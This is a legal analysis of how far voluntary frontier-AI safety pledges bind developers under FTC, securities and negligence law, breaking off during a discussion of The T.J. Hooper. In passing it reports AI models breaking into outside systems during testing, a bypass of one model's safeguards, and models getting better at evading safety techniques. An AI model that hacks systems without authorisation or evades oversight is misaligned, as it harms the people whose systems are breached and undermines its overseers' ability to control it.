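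The signatories briefly repeated the 2023 promises and added a new one. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In this framework, the developer would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explain how it would keep risks below them, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". "In the extreme", the signatories would not develop or deploy a model at all "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds".

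No other pledge to a government in this period contains an explicit promise to withhold a product. How much that promise constrains a company depends on its thresholds, which the company sets itself, with input from its home government "as appropriate". A company that sets a threshold very high will seldom have to withhold anything. The signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers' frameworks, found many of the resulting commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether a company had kept them.

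The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future" provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. A company can therefore loosen its framework openly without breaking the Seoul commitment, but it breaks the commitment if it quietly ignores the framework. So the framework, a company policy, is more important in law than the summit text that prompted it.

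### The June 2026 order and the fear of hardening

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed federal officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a "voluntary framework" for developers, both within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers "would be able to" ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

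Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize the creation of" any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, including frontier models. As the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order gives the government no power to stop a launch. The firm still considered it the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market to date. President Biden's 2023 order had required some developers to report on their models and safety tests, but had not encouraged them to hand over the models for examination before sale.

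The denial did not satisfy everyone who feared licensing. Trump had planned to sign a very similar draft on May 21 but canceled hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that voluntary review could become a requirement. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the draft. That version offered the government up to 90 days with a model, rather than the final order's 30, but it already denied any licensing power, so the objectors were evidently worried about something that such a clause could not prevent.

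The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described how this might happen under the heading "Voluntary today, baseline tomorrow". Once most leading developers submit their models, a developer that does not will look careless and may face informal pressure from officials or customers. A court might later treat submission as ordinary care. The "trusted partners" may get useful early access, which gives other companies a commercial reason to want models that have gone through the process. Because the criteria are classified, a developer may have to ask the government whether the framework covers it.

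Section 5(a) of the order preserves any authority that the law already gives an agency, so section 3(c) does not limit those powers. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. So if officials began to treat the 30-day review as compulsory, a developer could not sue on section 3(c) alone and would need an argument based on a statute or the Constitution.

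### The export control letter of June 12

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers and sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which notifies a company that it needs a license for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere. Fortune (2026) reported that this covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, including Americans, to be sure it complied.

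Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported that the company also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The department lifted the directive on June 30, after 18 days, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

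The episode shows what a developer risks by releasing a model that the government has not seen or does not trust. The government can cut off a large part of the market for a finished model overnight, which gives developers a strong reason to submit models before release, even if submission is voluntary. The order was not a punishment for refusing voluntary review, because officials had not yet designed the review. According to Mayer Brown's headline, the department authorized release to "specific trusted partners". For a time, then, a licensing order produced something close to the voluntary arrangement offered in the June order, with the government helping to decide who got the model.

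Submitting would not protect a developer either, because the order contains no safe harbor process, as BBB National Programs pointed out. A developer could give officials their 30 days and still receive a letter the next day. All this rests on one case, in which the government reversed its action within three weeks. But the government still has the power, and developers have now seen it used.

### The unpublished arrangements of August 2026

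On August 4 the administration presented its framework at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and those present agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from people familiar with the briefing, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, though one of Nolan's sources said that neither of those two conditions had a clear definition. Developers may hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which even their own employees would have limited access to it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be excluded.

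Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, objected that the framework was a rulebook for protecting the public and that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Both complaints are relevant to the framework's legal effect. A customer cannot claim that a promise misled her if she was never allowed to read it, and a court asked to treat the framework as industry practice would first have to obtain a copy. A company that refused a request from officials could not easily show that the framework permitted the refusal. Secrecy therefore makes it harder to base claims against developers on the framework, and may make it easier to use the framework to pressure them informally.

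### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is one page long. Donald Trump signed it on September 29 with six executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Over the preceding summer, according to PYMNTS, OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into outside systems during testing, sometimes without the targets noticing. The commitment's premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It sets out four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost entirely.

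The first layer is a set of "robust internal controls" to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also "ensure" that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A single break-in would violate this language if it promises a result. But if it only describes the purpose of the controls, a company whose model breaks into a hospital can argue that its controls were robust but failed anyway. The second reading fits the grammar better, because each company agrees to "implement" controls. None of the four layers mentions protecting model weights, which the 2023 commitments covered at some length.

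The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. In the third, each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to check the same things. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company acts on them. Directors are a sensible choice because managers who want to launch a product are badly placed to judge a recommendation to delay it.

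An analysis in the National Law Review listed the document's omissions. The document contains no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance and creates no government certification. It does not define an independent auditor or set qualifications and testing methods. The company may choose and pay the auditor and need not publish the results, so the public may have to take the company's word that it passed. The board committee has no instructions for what to do if an auditor finds a serious problem. The analysis acknowledged that some of these omissions are natural in a one-page agreement. Still, a company could hire a friendly consultant for a week and claim to have completed the third layer.

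The commitments had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories. According to the White House's account, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing Semafor, called the deadlines binding but added that no one knew what would happen to a company that missed them. "Binding" is probably too strong a word for a date by which a company will aim to hold a meeting. The deadline for hiring an auditor is different,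 because anyone will be able to ask on January 1 whether a company has one.

Lawyers have been most interested in a sentence near the end of the Joint Commitment, which says, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The signatories add that they are committed to the steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies". According to the National Law Review analysis, this suggests that the document could become a starting point for legislation rather than an alternative to it. Congress could require the four layers and leave the technical details to companies and auditors. The words "may" and "over time" don't commit any signatory to support a bill, but one that later told Congress that outside audits were unworkable would have to explain how that fits with its earlier commitment.

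### The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

The latest commitments are the least like a contract. King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, then led the drafting of ten principles. Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that backed the principles when they appeared on December 4. The principles include the view that "prudence at the frontier is common sense" and that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to the Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

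LaCasse reported that it was unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Their stated aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" (IT-Online, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, 2026), and the king has no power to regulate AI companies. The prime minister's attendance at the launch does not make the text a promise to the British government. A commitment to prudence also sets no deadline that a company could miss. The principles are most likely to be used in law as background in a dispute over whether a company that calls its products honest by design had designed them to deceive.

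### The White House's view

Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. On this view, the commitments are moral and practical undertakings that should take the place of rules.

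Trump's reason was that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. This has some merit, since the developers know their systems better than any agency does, and a detailed rule could go out of date even faster than in telecom. The June order rests on a second reason, that "overly burdensome regulation" would stifle the industry and with it the country's lead. Huang, standing with Trump, denied that innovation and safety conflict. If he is right, companies will largely police themselves out of self-interest.

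To deal with wrongdoing, Trump relied on the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and did not mention the FTC. Those agencies are better suited to pursuing criminals who misuse a model than to pursuing a developer that never hired the auditor it promised. The view is also hard to reconcile with the government's conduct in June, when it did not wait for Anthropic to police itself. Not every signatory treated the document as a permanent replacement for law, either; Zuckerberg told reporters, "This is a start."

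### The view that publication is enough

Like Kelley Drye in 2023, the libertarian think tank Cato Institute believes the FTC may be able to punish companies that break the Joint Commitment, because they made their promises in public. Cato writes that the government has "carved out a method to secure enforcement" while calling the policy self-regulation. Cato approves because companies remain free to choose an auditor and design their controls, but cannot lie about them.

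Cato also suggests that audit records could help courts distinguish recklessness from a true accident, and that the four layers might in time become an industry custom that counts even against a developer that never signed. Ropes & Gray made a similar point about voluntary review when it warned of "de facto standards of care". *Catastrophic Liability* takes a similar view of voluntary standards in general.

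No court has yet tested this argument on a pledge to the White House. It is strongest for specific terms, such as hiring an auditor, and weakest for vague ones, such as "robust". Cato itself asks who would decide whether controls are robust, and whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action. It also worries that the executive branch, which has no defined role under the document, could choose the punishment itself, including export controls of the kind used against Anthropic.

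### The view that only a statute can make them bind

According to the National Law Review analysis, there is "no legal consequence for failing to comply" with voluntary commitments in general. Lennett reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called the June order "voluntary" and said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, said after the August meeting that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The Biden administration took a similar position in 2023, when it obtained the companies' promises and wrote in the same document that managing AI's risks would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement".

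Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center put more weight on lawsuits. He told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm was "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" among developers. Judges as well as legislators can create liability, so his position does not quite require a statute first.

Consumer protection and negligence law still apply to a broken pledge, so critics go too far when they say that nothing follows from one legally. Their practical point still holds, because an FTC case comes after the breach and depends on commissioners willing to bring it, whereas a statute can require an audit in advance, define who qualifies as an auditor and give someone the right to see the results.

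### Where the views part

Suppose a signatory reaches January 2027 without an outside auditor, while its website still tells customers that it follows the White House accord. In February one of its models breaks into a hospital's network. Officials who share the White House's view would call the company and expect it to fix the problem. Under Cato's argument, the FTC would pursue the company over the claim on its website, and the hospital might sue. Sanders or Trahan would probably cite the case as proof that Congress should have acted. The White House and its critics largely agree on what the Joint Commitment legally requires, but they disagree about whether its lack of legal force is a fault. Cato and the critics disagree about what existing law can do.

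Several questions separate them:

- Is a pledge signed beside a president a statement to consumers, and is it definite enough to be false?
- Does a practice that six leading developers have promised become part of reasonable care, for them or for a rival that promised nothing?
- May a regulator give up a rule because companies have made promises, and how much evidence must it have that they are keeping them?
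- Have voluntary programs in other industries improved security when nobody could enforce them?
- Can a company use its commitments as a defense against regulators, injured people or the states?
- If the company rewrites its promise the week before it would have broken it, does anyone have a claim?

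## Whether breaking a public security promise is unlawful deception

The FTC can bring a deception case over a promise the company never meant to be binding. Such a case is often easy to make when the promise is on the company's own website, and harder when it was a pledge to a president.

### The 14-day promise under the FTC's test

The FTC (1983) set out its deception test in a letter to Congress, later appended to a decision. To be deceptive, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and must be material to that consumer's decisions, as the FTC repeated in the Federal Register (2016). The agency need not prove that the company intended to deceive. It also need not prove actual injury, as a legal outline from the ANA, the advertisers' trade association, notes.

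The cloud company's firm statement, "We patch critical flaws within 14 days", was false from the start if the company was taking 40 days when it posted it. If the company met the deadline for a year, then cut its security staff and fell behind, the statement became false at that point, because it is in the present tense and still on the website. The FTC also treats a factual claim as implying that the company has a reasonable basis for it. If the company has never measured its patching times, its statement could therefore be deceptive even before it misses a deadline.

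A reasonable customer would take 14 days to mean 14 days, and would probably assume that the promise covers the servers holding her files. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough for the FTC. The agency should also have little trouble showing that the promise is material, since it presumes that express claims are, and people who pay for storage care whether attackers can destroy what they store. The company's best defense is that it missed one deadline out of several hundred. The promise's absolute wording makes that defense imperfect, but the FTC would be unlikely to pursue a single missed deadline.

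Suppose the page had instead read "We aim to patch critical flaws within 14 days". A customer would understand that the company might sometimes fail, so a patch on day 30 would be little evidence of deception. The sentence would still convey that the company had this goal and was making some real effort to reach it. If its internal policy gave engineers 60 days, or it had two people to patch 9,000 servers, the statement would probably be misleading. If the company was trying hard and usually took 19 days, the statement probably would not be misleading. The words "aim to" change the evidence the FTC needs. A log of patching dates might be enough for the firm statement, but for the softer one investigators would need the company's internal plans, budgets and emails.

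Context can weaken the protection that hedged wording offers. The FTC considers the net impression a statement leaves, as Kelley Drye emphasized, so "we aim to" in small print would do little to protect a company whose headline promises to fix every flaw within two weeks.

### Promises about the future

In ordinary fraud law, a broken promise is generally fraudulent only if the speaker never meant to keep it. The FTC can treat more broken promises as deceptive. Its 1983 letter listed "failure to perform promised services" among the practices it had found deceptive, and also mentioned services promised "under a warranty or by contract" (FTC). But these examples are promises to customers about what they were buying, and a company can fairly argue that a one-time statement of policy is different.

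Most of the Joint Commitment is about what signatories will do in the future. If a signatory has no outside auditor in January 2027, that alone does not prove that it misled anyone when it signed in September 2026. The FTC would have a stronger case if it found that the company had never budgeted for an auditor or contacted one. The case would be stronger still if the company's website told customers in January that it *follows* the White House accord, because that would be a false statement about the present.

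Anthropic's website has a page, last updated on July 23, 2026, about how the company is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. "Meeting" is a claim about current practice, while "working towards" is much closer to "we aim to", so any deception case would depend on what Anthropic tells readers there about the particular commitment.

### Consumers, presidents and phone carriers

In FTC practice, a consumer can be a business as well as a household. If a company directs a statement at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For example, a hospital's security staff would read a patching promise more closely than someone storing holiday photos, and might ask which systems it covers.

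A president who receives a pledge is not acting as a customer, but the companies also made their pledges to the public, on television and on their own websites. The harder question is materiality, meaning whether the promise was likely to affect customers' choices. A promise to protect customers' files concerns the product they are paying for, but a promise to protect model weights mostly protects other people. If a criminal group steals a model and uses it to attack a water company, the developer's subscribers may notice no change in their chatbot. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with spreadsheets may never have thought about weight security. Materiality may be easier to show for business customers, since a bank might well choose a developer partly for its controls over what its models do. The FTC could use procurement questionnaires or surveys as evidence. It would need to prove the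 point because the presumption that express advertising claims are material may not extend to a pledge made at a ceremony.

A company could also raise a constitutional objection. The FTC's 2016 statement covers only commercial speech that the agency may regulate, and the company could argue that a pledge to the president on AI policy is political speech. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) suggests that this argument might fail. Nike had used press releases and letters to university officials to defend conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court classified those statements as commercial speech, partly because Nike was describing its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. However, the ruling interpreted California's statutes and the parties later settled, so it does not resolve the question for the FTC.

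Phone carriers have a simpler defense because the FTC Act exempts common carriers. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the exemption covers their common carrier services but not their other business. The FTC therefore could not bring a deception case over a carrier's promise about the security of ordinary phone calls, even if the carrier made the promise in its own name. State officials and the FCC would have to act instead.

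### The privacy program cases

The best precedents for enforcing a voluntary commitment come from two programs for transferring personal data from Europe. Under the US-EU Safe Harbor, which lasted from 2000 to 2015, an American company could receive such data if it certified each year to the Commerce Department that it followed a set of privacy principles. Privacy Shield replaced it and lasted until 2020. Joining either program was voluntary, but the FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part.

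In January 2014, twelve companies, including three National Football League teams, settled FTC charges that they had continued to claim certifications online after letting them lapse. The FTC did not have to show that any of them had mishandled Europeans' data, because the false claim of membership was enough to support the charges.

In a smaller number of cases, the FTC charged companies with breaking Safe Harbor's substantive principles. In 2011 it charged Google, which had kept its certification, with using information from Gmail to launch a social network, Buzz, without giving people the notice and choice that the program required. Kelley Drye adds that the agency has challenged companies' claims to follow the advertising industry's self-regulatory principles.

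These cases are good evidence that breaking a voluntary promise can be unlawful, but weaker evidence about AI pledges. Safe Harbor had written principles, a public list of members and an arrangement that expressly relied on the FTC for enforcement. Whether a certification has lapsed also has a yes or no answer, unlike whether a control is "robust". And the companies nearly always settled, as Kelley Drye concedes of the FTC's privacy cases generally, so judges seldom tested the agency's reasoning.

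### FTC v. Wyndham

The hotel company Wyndham fought the FTC's lawsuit. Hackers entered its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card details from more than 600,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham's privacy policy had promised industry standard practices, including encryption and firewalls. The FTC alleged that the company stored card numbers in readable text, used easily guessed passwords and let hotels connect poorly secured computers to its network. At least one hotel ran an operating system that had not received a security update in more than three years.

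The FTC sued Wyndham for both deception and unfairness, and the trial judge allowed both claims to proceed. Only the unfairness claim reached the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 2015 that court held that careless data security can be an unfair practice, and that Wyndham had fair notice of this even though the FTC had never issued a rule on the subject. The court did not rule on whether Wyndham's privacy policy was deceptive, although *Wyndham* is often cited as if it had. It did consider the policy relevant to unfairness, because customers are less able to avoid harm when a company attracts them with claims about security and then spends too little on it.

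After *Wyndham*, the FTC can bring an unfairness case over careless security even if the company made no security promises. Unfairness also suits a case in which an AI model breaks into a hospital's network, since the hospital may never have read the developer's promises or bought its product.

### Orders first, fines later

Wyndham settled with the FTC in December 2015. It paid no fine but accepted an order requiring a security program and regular outside assessments for 20 years. That is fairly typical for a first violation. If a company has not broken an order or an FTC rule, the agency can usually obtain a civil penalty only by showing that the company knowingly did something the agency had already condemned in a litigated case.

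Refunds are also difficult to obtain. According to an outline for the NYIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, the FTC can ask a federal court to stop a deceptive practice under section 13(b) of the FTC Act. For decades the agency also used that section to recover money for consumers, but the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the section does not allow this. The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower procedure, in which it first obtains an administrative order and then proves to a court that a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

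A company can face larger penalties for misleading the public once it is under an FTC order. Google paid nothing to the FTC over Buzz in 2011, but it accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices, including its compliance with privacy programs. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One of those charges concerned its claim to follow a voluntary code of the online advertising industry. Such an order gives the company a legal duty to keep its descriptions accurate, and each violation can now cost more than $50,000.

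An FTC order must be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required a "reasonable" security program without telling the company what to do. The FTC has written more detailed orders since. An order that told an AI developer only to maintain "robust" controls would be open to the same objection.

### State attorneys general

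State attorneys general have authority that Kelley Drye calls "virtually identical" to the FTC's, and their remedies are often stronger. For example, California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's unfair competition statute, and Texas's can seek up to $10,000 for each violation of its consumer protection statute. Neither state has to obtain an order first. The total could be large for a company with thousands of customers, although a judge would decide what counts as one violation and how much is appropriate.

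In 2024 Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI tools to hospitals, over claims that its product almost never produced false information. Texas relied on its ordinary consumer protection statute and needed no law about AI. (California now also has a specific ban on misleading safety statements by frontier developers.)

Injured customers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but many state statutes let them sue. California generally requires these customers, but not the attorney general, to prove that they lost money or property because they relied on the false statement.

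### Promises that mislead investors

A security promise written for customers can also mislead shareholders. Under the main federal antifraud rule, an investor must show that the defendant knowingly or recklessly made a material misstatement and that the misstatement caused the investor a loss. Investors may be able to prove loss more easily than customers can, because a company's share price tends to fall when the public learns of a serious break-in.

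Courts are reluctant to treat general codes of conduct as statements of fact. Hewlett-Packard had published ethical standards, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, had publicly stressed their importance. He resigned in 2010 after an investigation into his expense reports and his relationship with a contractor. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California rejected shareholders' claim that the code had misled them. The court reasoned that such a code is "inherently aspirational" and that publishing one does not promise that everyone will comply. Otherwise, almost any wrongdoing by an executive could become securities fraud. An AI developer could likewise argue that a principle such as "prudence at the frontier" is aspirational.

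The statements at issue in *SEC v. SolarWinds* were more specific. SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks. In December 2020, the public learned that Russian hackers had inserted malicious code into one of its products and used it to get into the systems of government agencies and companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sued the company and its head of security in 2023. Its case relied heavily on a security statement on SolarWinds's website, which described strong passwords and limits on employees' access. The SEC alleged that one password was "solarwinds123", that too many employees had administrator rights, and that staff knew the statement was inaccurate on both points.

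In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He found the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts about its commitment to security too general to mislead an investor, and he rejected claims about its risk disclosures and its first reports of the attack. But he let the fraud claim over the security statement proceed, at least on passwords and access controls. The statement could support that claim even though SolarWinds had written it for customers, because investors could read the website too.

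That is the most useful ruling so far on voluntary promises, because the judge distinguished specific statements from general ones within one company's publications. But he assumed the SEC's allegations were true, as judges must at that stage, and no trial followed. The SEC dropped the case on November 20, 2025, the same day the FCC rescinded its ruling on carriers' security. The SEC did not concede that the judge had been wrong, and other plaintiffs can still cite the ruling, but other judges do not have to follow it.

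### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic had to describe its safety promises to potential investors when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus became public on October 26, 2026. Buyers in a public offering can sue a company over a material misstatement in its registration statement without proving intent, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to describe those promises carefully.

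The term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI for humanity's benefit, appears 42 times in Anthropic's SEC filing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The company also warned that it "cannot assure" investors that it will achieve this purpose. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported that the company described its safeguards as "incomplete" and acknowledged that they "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The words "have been" matter because the federal appeals court that covers California has held, in cases against Alphabet and Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility.

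Anthropic was similarly cautious about its own decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it could not guarantee it would identify every capability it ought to restrict. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also warned that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", because the models have become better at evading some safety techniques. The Joint Commitment, which Dario Amodei had signed four weeks earlier, calls for robust controls to monitor whether models behave as intended. The two documents don't contradict each other, since a company can maintain the best controls available and still doubt them. An investor who read the prospectus could hardly claim that the company had promised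 its controls would succeed.

The filing also warns of a backlash from the public and Anthropic's own employees if the company departs from its commitments, according to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*, a Turkish news report. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's position on slowing AI development as a willingness to accept outside evaluators on its own but to do the rest only if the whole industry does. Such a condition narrows the promise much as the phrase "we aim to" does.

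These warnings protect Anthropic much better against shareholders than against the FTC. Few customers read a prospectus, and a qualification in one would not correct a misleading claim on a product page. An admission to investors might even help the FTC, as evidence that the company knew its safeguards had failed when it described them to customers.

### The case for enforcing the White House pledges

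In July 2023, Kelley Drye argued that the FTC could enforce the companies' AI commitments, pointing first to how publicly they had been made. Senior officials of all seven companies had affirmed the eight commitments at the White House, and at least some of the companies repeated them on their own websites. Microsoft's version added detail on cybersecurity and NIST's framework. The FTC can act on a promise that a company makes to consumers in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum, including, as the privacy program cases show, a promise to follow voluntary principles. Kelley Drye thought the commitments to test models internally and externally and to publish what they can and cannot do were specific enough to enforce immediately. The commitment to limit access to model weights seems at least as specific. The firm also expected the FTC to use its power.

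The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine was more cautious in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. It wrote that breaking the commitments "could expose" the companies to an FTC case, but stressed that the text mostly concerned future conduct and future models.

The most obvious defense is that the pledges are vague. Kelley Drye admitted that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" left wiggle room, but answered that the FTC would judge the pledges as an ordinary consumer would, not as a contracts lawyer would. That standard helps more against a company that relies on fine print than against one whose main text is vague, because an ordinary consumer who hears that a company is prioritizing research on social risks has learned almost nothing that could later prove false.

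Another reply is that those with the power to sue may not use it. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented in 2024 when the agency penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that the FTC should not punish a developer merely because customers might misuse its product. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts that the agency set aside the order about a year later, under his leadership. His objection would not protect a developer that lied about its own practices. In 2025 the FTC under Ferguson pursued Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing put the figure at 53%. A false claim to have hired an auditor would be closer to Workado's conduct than to Rytr's.

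Because the FTC has discretion, it may also act against some companies and not others. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic told investors its views on AI safety might bring it enforcement that similar rivals would not face. Vague pledges increase the risk of selective enforcement, because an agency can find a possible breach by almost any signatory and then choose which one to pursue.

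Enforcement also gives companies an incentive to promise less. If a specific statement can bring an investigation and a vague one cannot, lawyers will tend to recommend the vague one. The evidence from AI developers is mixed. Companies kept signing pledges after Kelley Drye's warning, but in 2026 Anthropic softened its own policy and recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributed the change to competition and did not mention the FTC. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes him as saying that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The legal incentive is real but probably weaker than the commercial one, at least while first violations bring no fine.

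### The FTC and AI developers in 2026

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, the day after the Joint Commitment, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reported that the agency took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A breach of the Joint Commitment cannot have prompted the investigation, which began before the commitment existed. The FTC could still consider the older pledges from 2023.

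In October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is at least considering a deception claim, which would require comparing what the companies told customers with what they did. The incident records would be relevant to both deception and unfairness.

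Ferguson has said publicly that existing law is adequate for now and that companies are responsible for what their AI agents do, comparing an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do. Zweifel-Keegan concluded that the FTC can enforce the September commitments and "will be watching". Ferguson attended the signing and sits on the White House's AI task force, so he cannot easily claim he was unaware of the pledge. But his involvement might also make him reluctant to embarrass the president by bringing a case against a signatory.

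Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said by October 1 whether it had found any violation. The FTC has also proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy, but no complaint based on a White House commitment appears to have become public, more than three years after Kelley Drye's prediction. The states have moved faster. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in October, the day before Engadget reported the FTC's subpoenas.

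## Whether a commitment sets the standard of care in a negligence suit

If an AI model breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital can sue the developer for negligence even if it never read the developer's commitments. Those commitments then matter as evidence of how much care the developer should have taken.

The hospital would have to prove four elements. The developer must have owed it a duty of care, which is a question for the judge. The developer must have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company in its position, which is normally a question for the jury. The breach must have caused the harm, which must have been foreseeable and would not have happened otherwise. The harm must also be of a kind that negligence law compensates. A commitment is most useful on the question of breach, because the jury needs a standard for judging the company's conduct.

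### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

Jurors often measure a company against its industry. If the cloud company took 30 days to patch a flaw, it could point out that the median time to patch flaws already under attack is 43 days. Its customer could reply that the British certification scheme allows only 14 days. Courts generally admit both kinds of evidence. Following industry custom tends to show reasonable care and departing from it tends to show fault, but neither decides the case. The leading case on industry custom involved two tugboats.

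On March 7, 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three barges of coal north. Around midnight on March 8 they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on that stretch of coast. They met a gale off New Jersey the next day, and the last barge in each tow leaked and sank after the tugs had taken off the crews. The owners of the coal and the barges blamed the tugs for not sheltering. The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio from Arlington twice a day, and on March 8 it had warned of rising easterly winds. No one on either tug heard the forecasts. The tugs' radios, including a homemade one on the *Montrose*, belonged to the captains rather than the tugs' owner, and neither worked properly.

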